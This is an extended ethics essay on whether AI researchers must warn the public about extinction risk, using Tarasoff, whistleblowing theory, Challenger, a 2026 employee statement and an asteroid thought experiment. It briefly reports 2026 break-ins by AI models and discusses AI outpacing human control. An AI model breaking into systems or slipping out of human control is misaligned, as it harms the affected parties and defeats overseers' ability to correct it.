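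A duty to warn requires only telling people something they don't know, so it doesn't depend on preventing the harm. If people have a right to know about a danger they are exposed to, the duty might hold even when they can do nothing about it.

The four arguments apply differently to researchers in different positions:

| Reason for the duty | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher | Outside academic | Retired pioneer | Does the warning need to succeed? |
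|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to help | Yes, if people will listen | Yes, unless quiet work helps more | Yes, if people will listen | Strong, because of fame | It needs some chance of helping |
| Contribution | Strong | Disputed | Depends on past research | Strong, for past work | No |
| Profession | Yes, especially for members | Yes, especially for members | Yes, especially for members | Weaker after retirement | No |
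| Special knowledge | Strong for unpublished facts | Strong for unpublished facts | Expertise only | Mostly expertise, as inside knowledge dates | No, but it must tell people something new |

### What the law requires of therapists

The best-known legal duty to warn comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman, whom Moore could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. The police held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational, and Moore's superior ordered staff to take no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

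The court started from the traditional rule that people have no general legal duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The rule has an exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court decided that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough, so a therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, which may mean warning that person. The police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

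In *Thompson*, four years later, the Supreme Court of California limited the duty to victims who are "readily identifiable". A county had released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill some young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because the threat was not aimed at any particular child. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He pointed out that doctors must warn patients whose medication makes driving dangerous, although nobody can predict which pedestrians those patients might hit.

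An AI researcher would struggle to meet either condition. Her relationship with her employer gives her no authority over the company, and an outside academic doesn't have such a relationship. The potential victims are everyone alive rather than a named individual. Tort law also works mainly by making people pay for damage afterwards, which would be impossible after human extinction.

The majority's practical reasons in *Thompson* apply only partly to superintelligence. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and the judges feared that there would be so many warnings that nobody would take notice. They also thought that most people already locked their doors and told their children to beware of strangers. The public has no comparable routine for superintelligence, so a warning could tell people something they hadn't already acted on. But a parent who hears about a violent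 neighbour can keep a child indoors. Nobody can protect a child from superintelligence that way, so a warning about it would mostly have to work by prompting political action.

*Tarasoff* is still relevant to what to do after a first attempt to prevent harm fails. Moore had tried to have Poddar confined, and the court held that this failure did not excuse the therapists from warning Tarasoff. It also said that a duty to prevail over one's superior would be "rather onerous". By analogy, a researcher might not have to persuade her managers but might still have to warn the people at risk. However, Tarasoff's parents would have had to show that their daughter died because nobody warned her, so whether a warning would have worked does matter legally.

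### How sure a researcher has to be

The therapists also argued that they couldn't reliably predict violence. Professional societies told the court that such predictions were wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only exercise the skill and care normal in their profession, and that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. Justice Mosk agreed with the court only because these therapists had allegedly predicted violence. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they "should have" foreseen, because he doubted the profession had reliable standards for predicting violence.

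Mosk's distinction is useful for AI, where nobody has an established method of predicting extinction. It would be unfair to blame a researcher for failing to predict it. But a researcher who already believes the risk is above 10% can't use the lack of a method as an excuse for ignoring her own belief.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He accepts that both sides include major figures, but thinks those who want to set the risk aside need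 far stronger evidence than those who raise it.

Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, which is 500,000 times higher. A risk per flight is not really comparable to a risk for the whole future, but most of the field already puts the risk far above any similar limit.

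Price's conclusion is about taking risks seriously, which might just mean investigating them. To get from there to a duty to warn, one also has to consider what a warning would achieve and what a false alarm would cost. Suppose the danger is real with probability p and would do harm H, a warning would remove a fraction r of that harm on average, and a false alarm would cost C. Then warning does more good than harm in expectation if:

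p × r × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + r × H)

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1 and H is 1,000,000. If a warning would remove 1% of the harm, it is worth giving whenever p is above about 0.01%. If it would remove only a millionth of the harm, p has to be above 50%. So a small probability of extreme harm is enough to justify a warning only if warnings have some effect. A researcher who expects hers to do almost nothing can't rely on the size of the harm alone, although she may still owe a warning because of what she helped to build or what she knows.

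Critics of these warnings think false alarms do more harm than they seem to. Silk complained in 2023 that researchers like Hinton hadn't explained how we would get from ChatGPT to Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, and that vague talk of losing control encourages the public to imagine science fiction. He thought the worries were hypothetical, while biased algorithms and predictive policing were already doing damage. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 have made loss of control less hypothetical, but they don't establish every step from there to extinction. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, according to the Hindustan Times. Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would affect, but he could still be right.

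Price compares the AI case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours against going ahead in freezing weather, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Boisjoly knew which part would fail and why, whereas Coxon's evidence is much less direct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he worried about where competition would lead, since "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is a reasonable inference about incentives, but expertise in pretraining doesn't make someone an expert on how companies and governments will behave.

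Price recognises that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI. He notes that NASA had institutions for judging its engineers' advice, though those institutions failed, while AI had none yet. He thinks that until AI has such institutions, responsibility falls on anyone able to influence the discussion. This view extends the duty to more people, but the lack of institutions also makes mistakes more dangerous, because nobody checks a warning before millions of people read it.

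Researchers can have a duty to warn about small risks and still be held to a high standard for what they say. Someone who puts the risk at 2%, and can explain why in terms that other researchers would find reasonable, has enough evidence to warn people that it is 2%, but not to tell them that they are going to die. IEEE's requirement to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data" amounts to roughly this standard, as does the ACM's caution about misguided reports. Researchers need to explain their estimates because almost any imaginable catastrophe would meet a threshold of 1 in 10 million if people could invent the probability. Neither Price's principle nor the codes can specify exactly how good the reasons must be.

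US whistleblower law sets a stricter test, though it protects people who speak and doesn't require anyone to. It covers government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that this may be hard to prove for powerful AI, because experts disagree about the risks and their timing is hard to predict. It cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. That would help a researcher who is unsure about the danger, but it wouldn't cover one who is sure of the danger and thinks disclosing it would be futile.

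## Whether a small chance of success removes the duty

The best-known theory of whistleblowing sides with the researcher who stays silent because she expects to fail. Richard De George, an American business ethicist, set it out in 1981 in an article about engineers and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. De George thought that engineers may go public about a dangerous product if they meet three conditions:

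1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. If their immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

He thought they have a duty to go public only if they meet two more:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong.
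5. They have strong evidence that going public "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

Other versions soften the fifth condition. *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a TU Delft course page for engineers, requires only that the engineer have grounds for thinking that disclosure will "(probably) prevent the harm at reasonable cost". Someone who expects to fail still does not meet this condition.

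A researcher at a frontier company who fears superintelligence meets the first condition if her fears are correct. The second and third are easy to meet but don't quite fit her case, because De George was thinking of managers who don't know about a danger or won't admit it, and some of her superiors may already agree with her. The fourth is hard to meet while experts disagree so much. Even if she meets it, she fails the fifth, since "probably" presumably means a chance above 50%, and hardly anyone who has warned about AI seems to think a single warning is that likely to work. The condition excuses a researcher who thinks her warning has a 40% chance of working as fully as one who thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance.

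Even a large group could fail the condition. In the earlier invented example, in which warnings raise the chance of a slowdown from 2% to 5%, the warnings of all the worried researchers together would probably not prevent anything. The members of a group that could succeed may also fail the condition. Suppose 1,000 researchers would almost certainly stop the race if they all spoke, but any smaller number would fail. If each expects the others to stay silent, each can truthfully say that her own warning probably won't prevent the harm. Under De George's theory, none of them would then have a duty to warn.

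Under De George's theory, a researcher whose warning will probably fail may still give it once she has met the first three conditions. The warning is then supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

### The case for excusing her

The usual defence of the fifth condition is based on the sacrifice whistleblowers make, since colleagues often treat them badly. An unsigned article on CIO Wiki derives the condition from a general rule that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for other people's interests, even important interests. Most people would call someone a hero for running into a burning house to save a stranger. If the stranger had only a 1% chance of surviving even with help, hardly anyone would blame a passer-by for staying outside.

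*How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* applies similar reasoning to scientists who discovered misconduct but felt that reporting it would achieve little and put them at serious risk. According to the article, reporting in such a case would be praiseworthy but beyond what duty requires, and might even do more harm than good. The article cites the philosopher Swanton's warning against trying to be "virtuous beyond your strength".

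A small chance of success is a good reason not to demand that a junior employee wreck her career for a post that people will forget in a week. But that is because she would sacrifice a lot to achieve little, not because the duty ends whenever the chance of success falls below 50%. About nine in ten people whose hearts stop outside a hospital die, so a paramedic who starts chest compressions usually expects to fail. She still has a duty to start, and she would rightly lose her job if she refused because the patient would probably die anyway.

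The sacrifice argument therefore supports a sliding scale, on which a researcher has to give up less for a warning that is less likely to work. A famous, retired pioneer with a secure income would lose little by warning people, so a low chance of success is a poor excuse for him not to. The words "at reasonable cost" in the TU Delft version suggest such a scale, but the word "probably" conflicts with it.

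### Davis's paradox of failure

Michael Davis, a philosopher who works on engineering ethics, thinks the standard theory clashes with what we know about real whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists three problems Davis called the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal and often have little reason to expect that they will. Brink News' *Where Were the Whistleblowers When You Need Them?* also reports that few whistleblowers bring about significant change. If the standard theory were correct, hardly any whistleblowers would have had a duty to speak, yet many seem to have done what they ought to have done.

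Davis tested his view on Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The fullest account of Roger Boisjoly's actions is *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, by Russell Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican. After a cold-weather launch in January 1985, Roger Boisjoly found that hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Tests that March supported his suspicion that cold was to blame. An O-ring lost contact with its sealing surface for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for ten minutes at 50°F.

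Boisjoly wrote to a vice president of his company, Morton Thiokol, in July 1985 that a failure of the shuttle's seals could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company assigned five full-time engineers to the problem, out of 2,500 people working on the shuttle. In October, he described the seals to about 130 outside experts, but NASA had told him to ask only for suggestions and not to say how urgent the problem was. On the night before the launch, with a low of 18°F forecast, he and a colleague persuaded the company to recommend waiting until the seals were warmer than 53°F. NASA objected. A senior manager then told the vice president for engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers voted to launch.

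Up to then, Boisjoly had mostly dissented in private, and his July memo was marked "Company Private". He blew the whistle only after the explosion, when he gave his memos to the presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, and contradicted a manager's account of the decision. The company took him off its investigation team the next day and later excluded him from the redesign of the seals. One executive scolded him for "airing the company's dirty laundry". Boisjoly went on extended sick leave in the July after the explosion. He later said that he would testify again, because he couldn't keep his self-respect if he let the personal consequences decide what he did.

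Roger Boisjoly testified about the Challenger disaster after the seven astronauts had died, so his testimony could not save them. If a duty to blow the whistle requires a good chance of preventing the harm, it is hard to see how he had that duty. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's conclusion that the duty comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm".

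Kline replies that Davis's supposed paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory or misreadings of its model cases, including *Challenger*. The facts of *Challenger* partly support this reply. Boisjoly's honest testimony wasn't futile, because NASA was going to fly the shuttle again and Morton Thiokol was redesigning the seals, so what he said could help prevent another accident. He also testified before a presidential commission, a much better audience than most whistleblowers get. And a witness at an official inquiry ought to answer truthfully whether or not it will do any good, so his duty to do so may have had little to do with whistleblowing.

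A defender of De George could also say that Boisjoly did more than he had to. The standard theory permits people to exceed their duties, so it would be odd to object to it because Boisjoly did. Davis needs the stronger judgement that Boisjoly would have done wrong by staying quiet. Many people would agree, but perhaps only because he was a witness.

The night before the launch is a better test of the fifth condition. After the conference call, Boisjoly wrote that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe. Suppose he could have telephoned the crew, and thought there was a 5% chance that they would believe him and refuse to fly. Under the fifth condition, he would have had no duty to call. That seems wrong, because a 5% chance of saving seven people is worth a phone call, and probably some trouble at work too.

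So Davis is right that the fifth condition is too strict, although his own example doesn't prove it. But the phone call has a small chance of success, so a defender of the standard theory can still say that a caller with no chance has no duty to call.

### Which act the duty is about

A researcher who can't prevent a catastrophe can still publish a warning, so the principle that "ought implies can" doesn't excuse her silence. But a duty requires more than the ability to carry it out. For example, she could write her warning on paper and bury it in the garden, but nobody thinks she has a duty to do that.

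Whether a small chance of success removes a researcher's duty to warn depends on why she would have to warn. Suppose a nurse ought to fetch a bandage because she ought to treat a wound. If the patient dies before she gets it, she can still fetch the bandage, but she no longer has any reason to. A duty to warn that exists only to prevent a catastrophe would likewise lapse if prevention were impossible. It would not lapse merely because prevention was unlikely, just as the nurse can't stop fetching bandages because most patients with such wounds die.

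One could also say that the researcher has a duty to *try* to prevent the catastrophe. People can try to do things they will probably fail at, so this duty still applies when the chance of success is small. It may not apply if she is certain that prevention is impossible, since it is doubtful that anyone can try to do something while certain it can't be done. A duty to try also doesn't specify a method, so she might fulfil it through quiet safety work instead of a public warning.

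If the researcher instead owes people the information itself, De George's fifth condition rests on a mistake about the duty's purpose. But a defender of the standard theory need not accept such a duty, so we should also ask how much a duty aimed only at prevention can require when the chance of success is small.

### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

In the invented example, widespread warnings lower the overall risk of catastrophe from 49.2% to 48.0%. Suppose that 1,000 people give those warnings and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Then:

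- the total reduction in risk is 1.2 percentage points, or 0.012
- the average share of each person who warns is 0.012 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000012, or 0.0012 percentage points
- that share is worth 0.000012 × 8 billion = 96,000 lives in expectation

The same number follows from the chance that a single warning causes a slowdown. Together, the warnings raise the chance of a slowdown by three percentage points, so each has on average about a one in 33,000 chance of causing one. A slowdown would cut the risk from 50% to 10%, saving 3.2 billion lives in expectation, and one 33,000th of that is about 96,000 lives.

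If these numbers were even roughly right, a researcher could be more than 99.99% sure of failing, and warning the public would still do far more good in expectation than most people do in a lifetime. Counting future generations would make the figure larger. A theory of duty would be strange if it gave no weight to an expected 96,000 lives saved just because the chance of saving anyone was small.

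These numbers are invented, however, and nobody knows the real ones. Anyone who estimates the effect at 1.2 percentage points is guessing how voters, governments and companies would react, and how much safer a slowdown would be. But the argument can tolerate a large overestimate of the effect. If the true effect were 10,000 times smaller, the average warning would still save between nine and ten lives in expectation, which is enough to justify an awkward conversation with one's manager and perhaps the loss of a job.

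The argument fails if it is wrong about whether warnings help or harm. Warnings might, for example, convince a government that superintelligence is a prize it has to win first. Suppose they raise the chance of a slowdown as before but also raise the risk from an unchecked race from 50% to 51.3%. That would cancel the whole benefit, because 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.513 is about 0.492, the risk when everyone stays silent. A researcher would need very good judgment to rule out a change that small.

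The researcher doesn't need to rule out the possibility that her warning will raise the risk, but she does need some reason to think it is more likely to lower it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her warning lowers the risk by 0.0012 percentage points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 96,000 lives to 19,200, which is still enormous. With odds of 50–50, it falls to zero. So if she can't tell whether her warning is more likely to raise or lower the risk, the size of the stakes gives her no reason to speak, because wrongly speaking would be as terrible as wrongly staying silent.

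The remaining worry is that tiny probabilities of vast stakes could govern what people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who promises his victim, Blaise Pascal, an astronomically large reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Any way of reasoning that leads Pascal to hand over the wallet is flawed.

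Treating very small probabilities as zero is a bad rule for people who could act together, because it can discard every part of a worthwhile effort. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man in his fifties would die within a day. An average warning in the example falls below that limit, so Buffon would ignore each of the 1,000 warnings, even though together they lower the risk by more than one percentage point, which he would take seriously.

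A warning about AI also differs from the mugger's promise because people can investigate its chance of success. Pascal has only the mugger's word, and the promise becomes more suspicious as it grows. The chance that a warning helps depends on ordinary things, such as whether legislators read the news and whether companies can verify an agreement to slow down. People can study these and change their minds. Until they have, a figure like 96,000 mainly shows that a small chance of success is compatible with a strong reason to speak, and it can't establish that any actual researcher has such a reason.

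### One voice among many

Dividing the total effect by 1,000 also assumes that each person's warning has some effect. But a researcher decides only whether 1,000 people or 999 will warn the public, and that difference may not change the outcome. If enough others speak, they will succeed without her, and if too few do, they will fail even with her help. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection, and they have mostly argued about it in the context of voting, climate change and eating meat.

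Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Every 25th purchase triggers an order for another crate, and the other purchases have no effect on the order. A customer who doesn't know how many others have bought chickens has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average she is responsible for one. If warnings work the same way, some number of them will lead a committee to hold a hearing or a newspaper to put the story on its front page, though a researcher can't know which warning will do it. A small chance of causing the whole effect may then be worth as much as an equal share of it.

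Mark Budolfson answered that the chance of triggering a change often differs from one person's share of it. Real supply chains contain waste and spare stock that absorb small changes in demand, so someone who knows this can expect her own purchase to have much less than the average effect. Likewise, an official who ignored 900 warnings about AI will probably ignore the next one. Kagan's calculation works if the researcher has no idea where the trigger is, but if she has good evidence that it is far away, her expected effect is close to zero even when the average effect is large.

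Suppose legislators will act once 1,000 researchers have spoken, achieving the entire reduction of 1.2 percentage points. A researcher who is sure that only 200 to 300 others will speak has practically no chance of making the difference. If she instead thinks any number of others from 950 to 1,049 is equally likely, she has a one in 100 chance of being the thousandth. Her expected contribution is then 0.012 percentage points, or 960,000 lives, which is ten times the average share. Budolfson's point can therefore raise the value of a warning as well as lower it. But a researcher needs some evidence about which situation she is in, whether she invokes the average or says "my voice won't matter."

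Julia Nefsky thinks that an act can help even if it has no chance of making the difference, and that both sides are too quick to assume otherwise. If 20 people push a car out of a ditch when 15 would be enough, the car would still get out without any one of them, but it would be perverse to say that none of them helped. According to Nefsky, an act can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in that way. The pushers meet this test as long as nobody knows yet that there are enough of them.

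If companies might fail to slow down partly because too few researchers spoke up, then a researcher who warns the public is helping, however small her chance of being decisive. This is closer to how people usually think about collective efforts than asking whether one person's warning would be decisive. The reasoning doesn't apply to a researcher who believes that no number of warnings would be enough, because on her view a lack of warnings would not be why companies failed to slow down.

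Nefsky also says little about how strong a reason to help is. If 20 people are already pushing the car and a 21st has a bad back, he can reasonably stand aside. On her account, a researcher can't excuse herself by saying that one contribution is pointless, but she still has to compare what hers would add with the burden of making it and with what else she could do.

### Who is waiting for whom

One person's decision to speak can affect another's, though the discussion so far has treated other people's warnings as fixed. Brian Russell, an engineer who was present for the call on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, told the Rogers Commission that he had wondered whether he would have the courage to say no if asked, and "whether I would be alone". He didn't think he would be, according to Russell Boisjoly and colleagues, but the four managers voted without him.

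The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of situation in 1978, with riots as his main example. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. In a group of ten researchers who are all worried about AI, the first might have a threshold of 0, meaning she will speak even if nobody else has. The second might have a threshold of 1, the third a threshold of 2, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first researcher speaks, the second does too, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

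If the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still speak, but no one would follow her because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, yet an observer would think that the whole profession was alarmed in the first case and that one eccentric was in the second.

The value of a single warning therefore depends on the researcher's position in the sequence. In the original group, if the second researcher stays silent, the eight people after her stay silent too, so by speaking she adds nine voices, while the tenth adds only her own. Dividing the credit equally would badly underrate the second and overrate the tenth. None of them can easily tell which position she is in, because people's thresholds are not visible to others.

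A researcher who sees almost nobody speaking therefore shouldn't conclude that almost nobody agrees with her, or that her own warning would change nothing. Others may be waiting for a second person to speak, and she could be that person. But if she is the first to speak and everyone else is waiting for five, she will accomplish little. Both cases are possible under the model, which can't be used to tell which is more likely.

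The threshold model counts how many people have spoken but ignores who they are, and one chief scientist may influence others more than 50 junior engineers would. It also ignores that thresholds can change when something alarming happens. Several researchers publicly backed Coxon soon after he resigned. This is consistent with a cascade, but the break-ins by AI models that summer could have moved all of them independently.

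### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies signed a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It begins with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better. It then warns of "a real risk" that once AI automates AI research, AI's capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

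This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison made in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, but they might all prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. Telling a company that racing is dangerous doesn't get it out of this situation, because it needs some assurance about what the others will do.

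The signatories made a modest request that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at the time. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for how to do it.

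In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the statement's restraint was deliberate and wise. The wording separates preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, uses "pace" instead of "pause", and doesn't spell out the threat of extinction, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. In Granovetter's terms, a milder text lowers thresholds, meaning that people need to see fewer others sign before they sign too. It also weakens the warning, because readers learn that many employees want the option of slowing down but not how many think AI could kill everyone. Some employees did say this in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation "a deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive.

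Stan reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day the statement was released. Willison (2026) quotes a count of 1,324 by 2 August, an increase of about 17%. Two days later, US Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). His support is an early sign of political attention, but it is far short of an international agreement.

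The growth fits a threshold model only loosely. Some employees may have signed because they saw how many others had, while others may have heard about the statement late. Mowshowitz also quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% overall. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 96% disagreed, never saw the statement, or were waiting for more colleagues to sign.

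John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two researchers at rival companies might both privately want a slowdown, while each assumes that the other is happy to race. Once both have publicly signed the same statement, each knows the other's view and knows that the other knows theirs.

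This matters because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did has to know that the danger is real and also believe that its rivals see it, and that they believe the company sees it too. A private survey with identical results would tell its readers what the staff thought, but it wouldn't give the staff this confidence in one another. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, records 867 named signatures and 267 anonymous ones. The anonymous signers added to the total, but their own colleagues couldn't tell who they were.

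Even with common knowledge that they are all afraid, the companies could keep racing, because none of them can check whether the others have stopped. That is why the signatories also asked for technical and governance tools. But a thousand signatures can create that common knowledge even if the odds of preventing a catastrophe stay poor. Under De George's fifth condition, this benefit doesn't count unless the harm will probably be prevented in the end.

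The sacrifice argument also does little to excuse a researcher who did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it, so most of their employees could probably have signed without risking their jobs. A researcher who agreed with the statement but thought governments would ignore it could still have signed to show her colleagues that they were not alone. Expecting the effort to fail was, on its own, a weak reason not to sign.

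## Telling people about a danger nobody can avert

Someone who signs a statement to show her colleagues they are not alone still hopes it will lead to action. It is harder to see why a researcher should say anything if she thinks nobody could prevent the catastrophe. Hardly any AI researchers think this, but an asteroid that nobody can stop is a clear example of such a case.

### The unstoppable asteroid

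Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in a month and kill everyone. No rocket can divert it and no shelter is deep enough. Should they tell the public?

Geoffrey Sommer, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought the public should not be told about an asteroid impact that would cause extinction and could not be avoided. "If an extinction-type impact is inevitable, then ignorance for the populace is bliss," he said at a scientific meeting in Denver in February 2003, according to The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*. He reasoned that a warning is useful only if people can intercept the asteroid or get out of its way. If they can do neither, the warning won't reduce the damage, and it does further harm when the public and policymakers overreact. Dye (2003), in *The Time Is Now*, reports that the remark angered so many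 people that Sommer stopped giving interviews about it.

Lee Clarke, a sociologist who studies disasters, told the same meeting that people rarely lose control when one happens. He based this on five decades of research on earthquakes, tornadoes and plane crashes. SpaceDaily's *The Human Dimensions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003) also reports his view that officials who hide information for fear of hysteria may lose the public's trust.

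Clarke's evidence doesn't quite apply to Sommer's case. People in an earthquake can still hope to survive it, and nobody has studied a population that knew it had a month left to live. Losing the public's trust also matters less when people have only a month left. A better practical objection to secrecy is that the secret would probably get out, since astronomers in many countries watch the same sky. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists track space junk to avert pretty-big-bangs*, asteroid researcher Richard Binzel said that openness about the data was better than appearing guilty of a cover-up, though he was talking about less certain alarms.

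But if the secret would not get out, Sommer's argument depends on his assumption that the only good a warning can do is reduce the damage. De George's fifth condition for whistleblowing depends on much the same assumption.

### A right to know

A woman with a month to live might want to stop working, make up with her brother, or take her children to the sea. If the astronomers who know about the danger keep quiet, she will spend much of that month at work. She will never find out what she missed, but other people will have decided how she spent the end of her life, in a way she would not have chosen.

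The argument from a right to know generalises from her case. People are entitled to run their own lives, and they can't do that if someone hides a fact that would change nearly all their plans. So those who know such a fact must not hide it, even if knowing it won't help anyone live a day longer.

Astronomers could hide an unavoidable danger from people by lying, refusing to answer questions, or not bringing it up. The argument against hiding it is strongest in the case of lying, because a liar uses people's trust to make their decisions for them. Sommer came close to recommending lying when he spoke of an opportunity to "spin the problem" while the danger was still uncertain. It is harder to show that astronomers have a duty to volunteer the news, and the strength of that duty depends partly on how much the news would change the way people live.

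How useful such a warning is depends on how much time is left. If an unstoppable asteroid were 30 years away, people would want to take it into account when deciding whether to have children, what to train for and how much to save. Warnings about AI mostly concern years rather than weeks, so people could use them in the same way. But a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would change most people's plans much less than certain extinction would, so their claim to be told is proportionately weaker.

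### What doctors tell patients

Doctors have long had to decide whether to tell patients about illnesses they cannot cure. Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, but within about 20 years nearly all preferred to tell them. Even when no treatment will save a patient, she can use the information to refuse a painful operation, settle her affairs or say goodbye. Concealment can also leave a patient lonely. In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, the dying man suffers most from everyone's pretence that he is merely ill.

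Good doctors try to find out first how much the patient wants to know, and Huntington's disease shows why. The disease destroys nerve cells in the brain, usually from middle age. Each child of someone who has it has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and a blood test can detect the gene decades before any symptoms. When the test was introduced, doctors had no way to prevent or slow the disease. Most people at risk have chosen not to take the test, and clinics respect that choice. If people can reasonably prefer not to know when or how they will die, then announcing the asteroid takes that choice away from those who would have made it.

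However, people who decline the test usually know that they are at risk, so their choice supports a right to avoid the details more than a right never to hear of the danger. Someone who has heard that many AI researchers fear extinction can likewise choose whether to look up their estimates. An asteroid with a known impact date leaves no such choice, because anyone who hears of the danger also learns the outcome.

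Doctors also recognise a narrow exception, known as therapeutic privilege, for information that would seriously harm the patient. A doctor might delay bad news for someone who is acutely suicidal. Neither ordinary distress nor a suspicion that the patient will make a foolish decision is enough. If distress were enough, doctors could withhold almost any bad news. Sommer's argument in effect applies this exception to everyone, without assessing whether the information would seriously harm each person.

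Some people would react terribly to the news. If it led to one violent death for every 10,000 people, 800,000 people would die. Each would lose at most a month, or about 67,000 years of life in total, while the last month of everyone alive adds up to about 667 million years. So whether to tell people would depend mainly on how everyone else spent their month. Many might spend it in dread, and it is hard to say how that compares with the value of spending the month knowing the truth.

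If the astronomers were wrong about the asteroid, the 800,000 people would each lose decades. A false announcement of certain death would be one of the worst mistakes ever made, so the speaker needs to be far surer of the facts than for an ordinary warning.

### Nobody can ask the public first

A doctor can ask a patient how much they would like to know. But asking everyone on Earth that question about a particular asteroid would reveal the danger. Once it is on the news, people who wanted to stay ignorant no longer can.

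Families with Huntington's disease face a small version of this problem. Suppose a young woman's paternal grandfather had the disease and her father has refused to be tested. If she takes the test and has the gene, she will know that her father has it too, but she can try to keep that from him. A warning on the news would reach people who don't want to know as well as those who do, so either broadcasting it or withholding it would go against some people's wishes.

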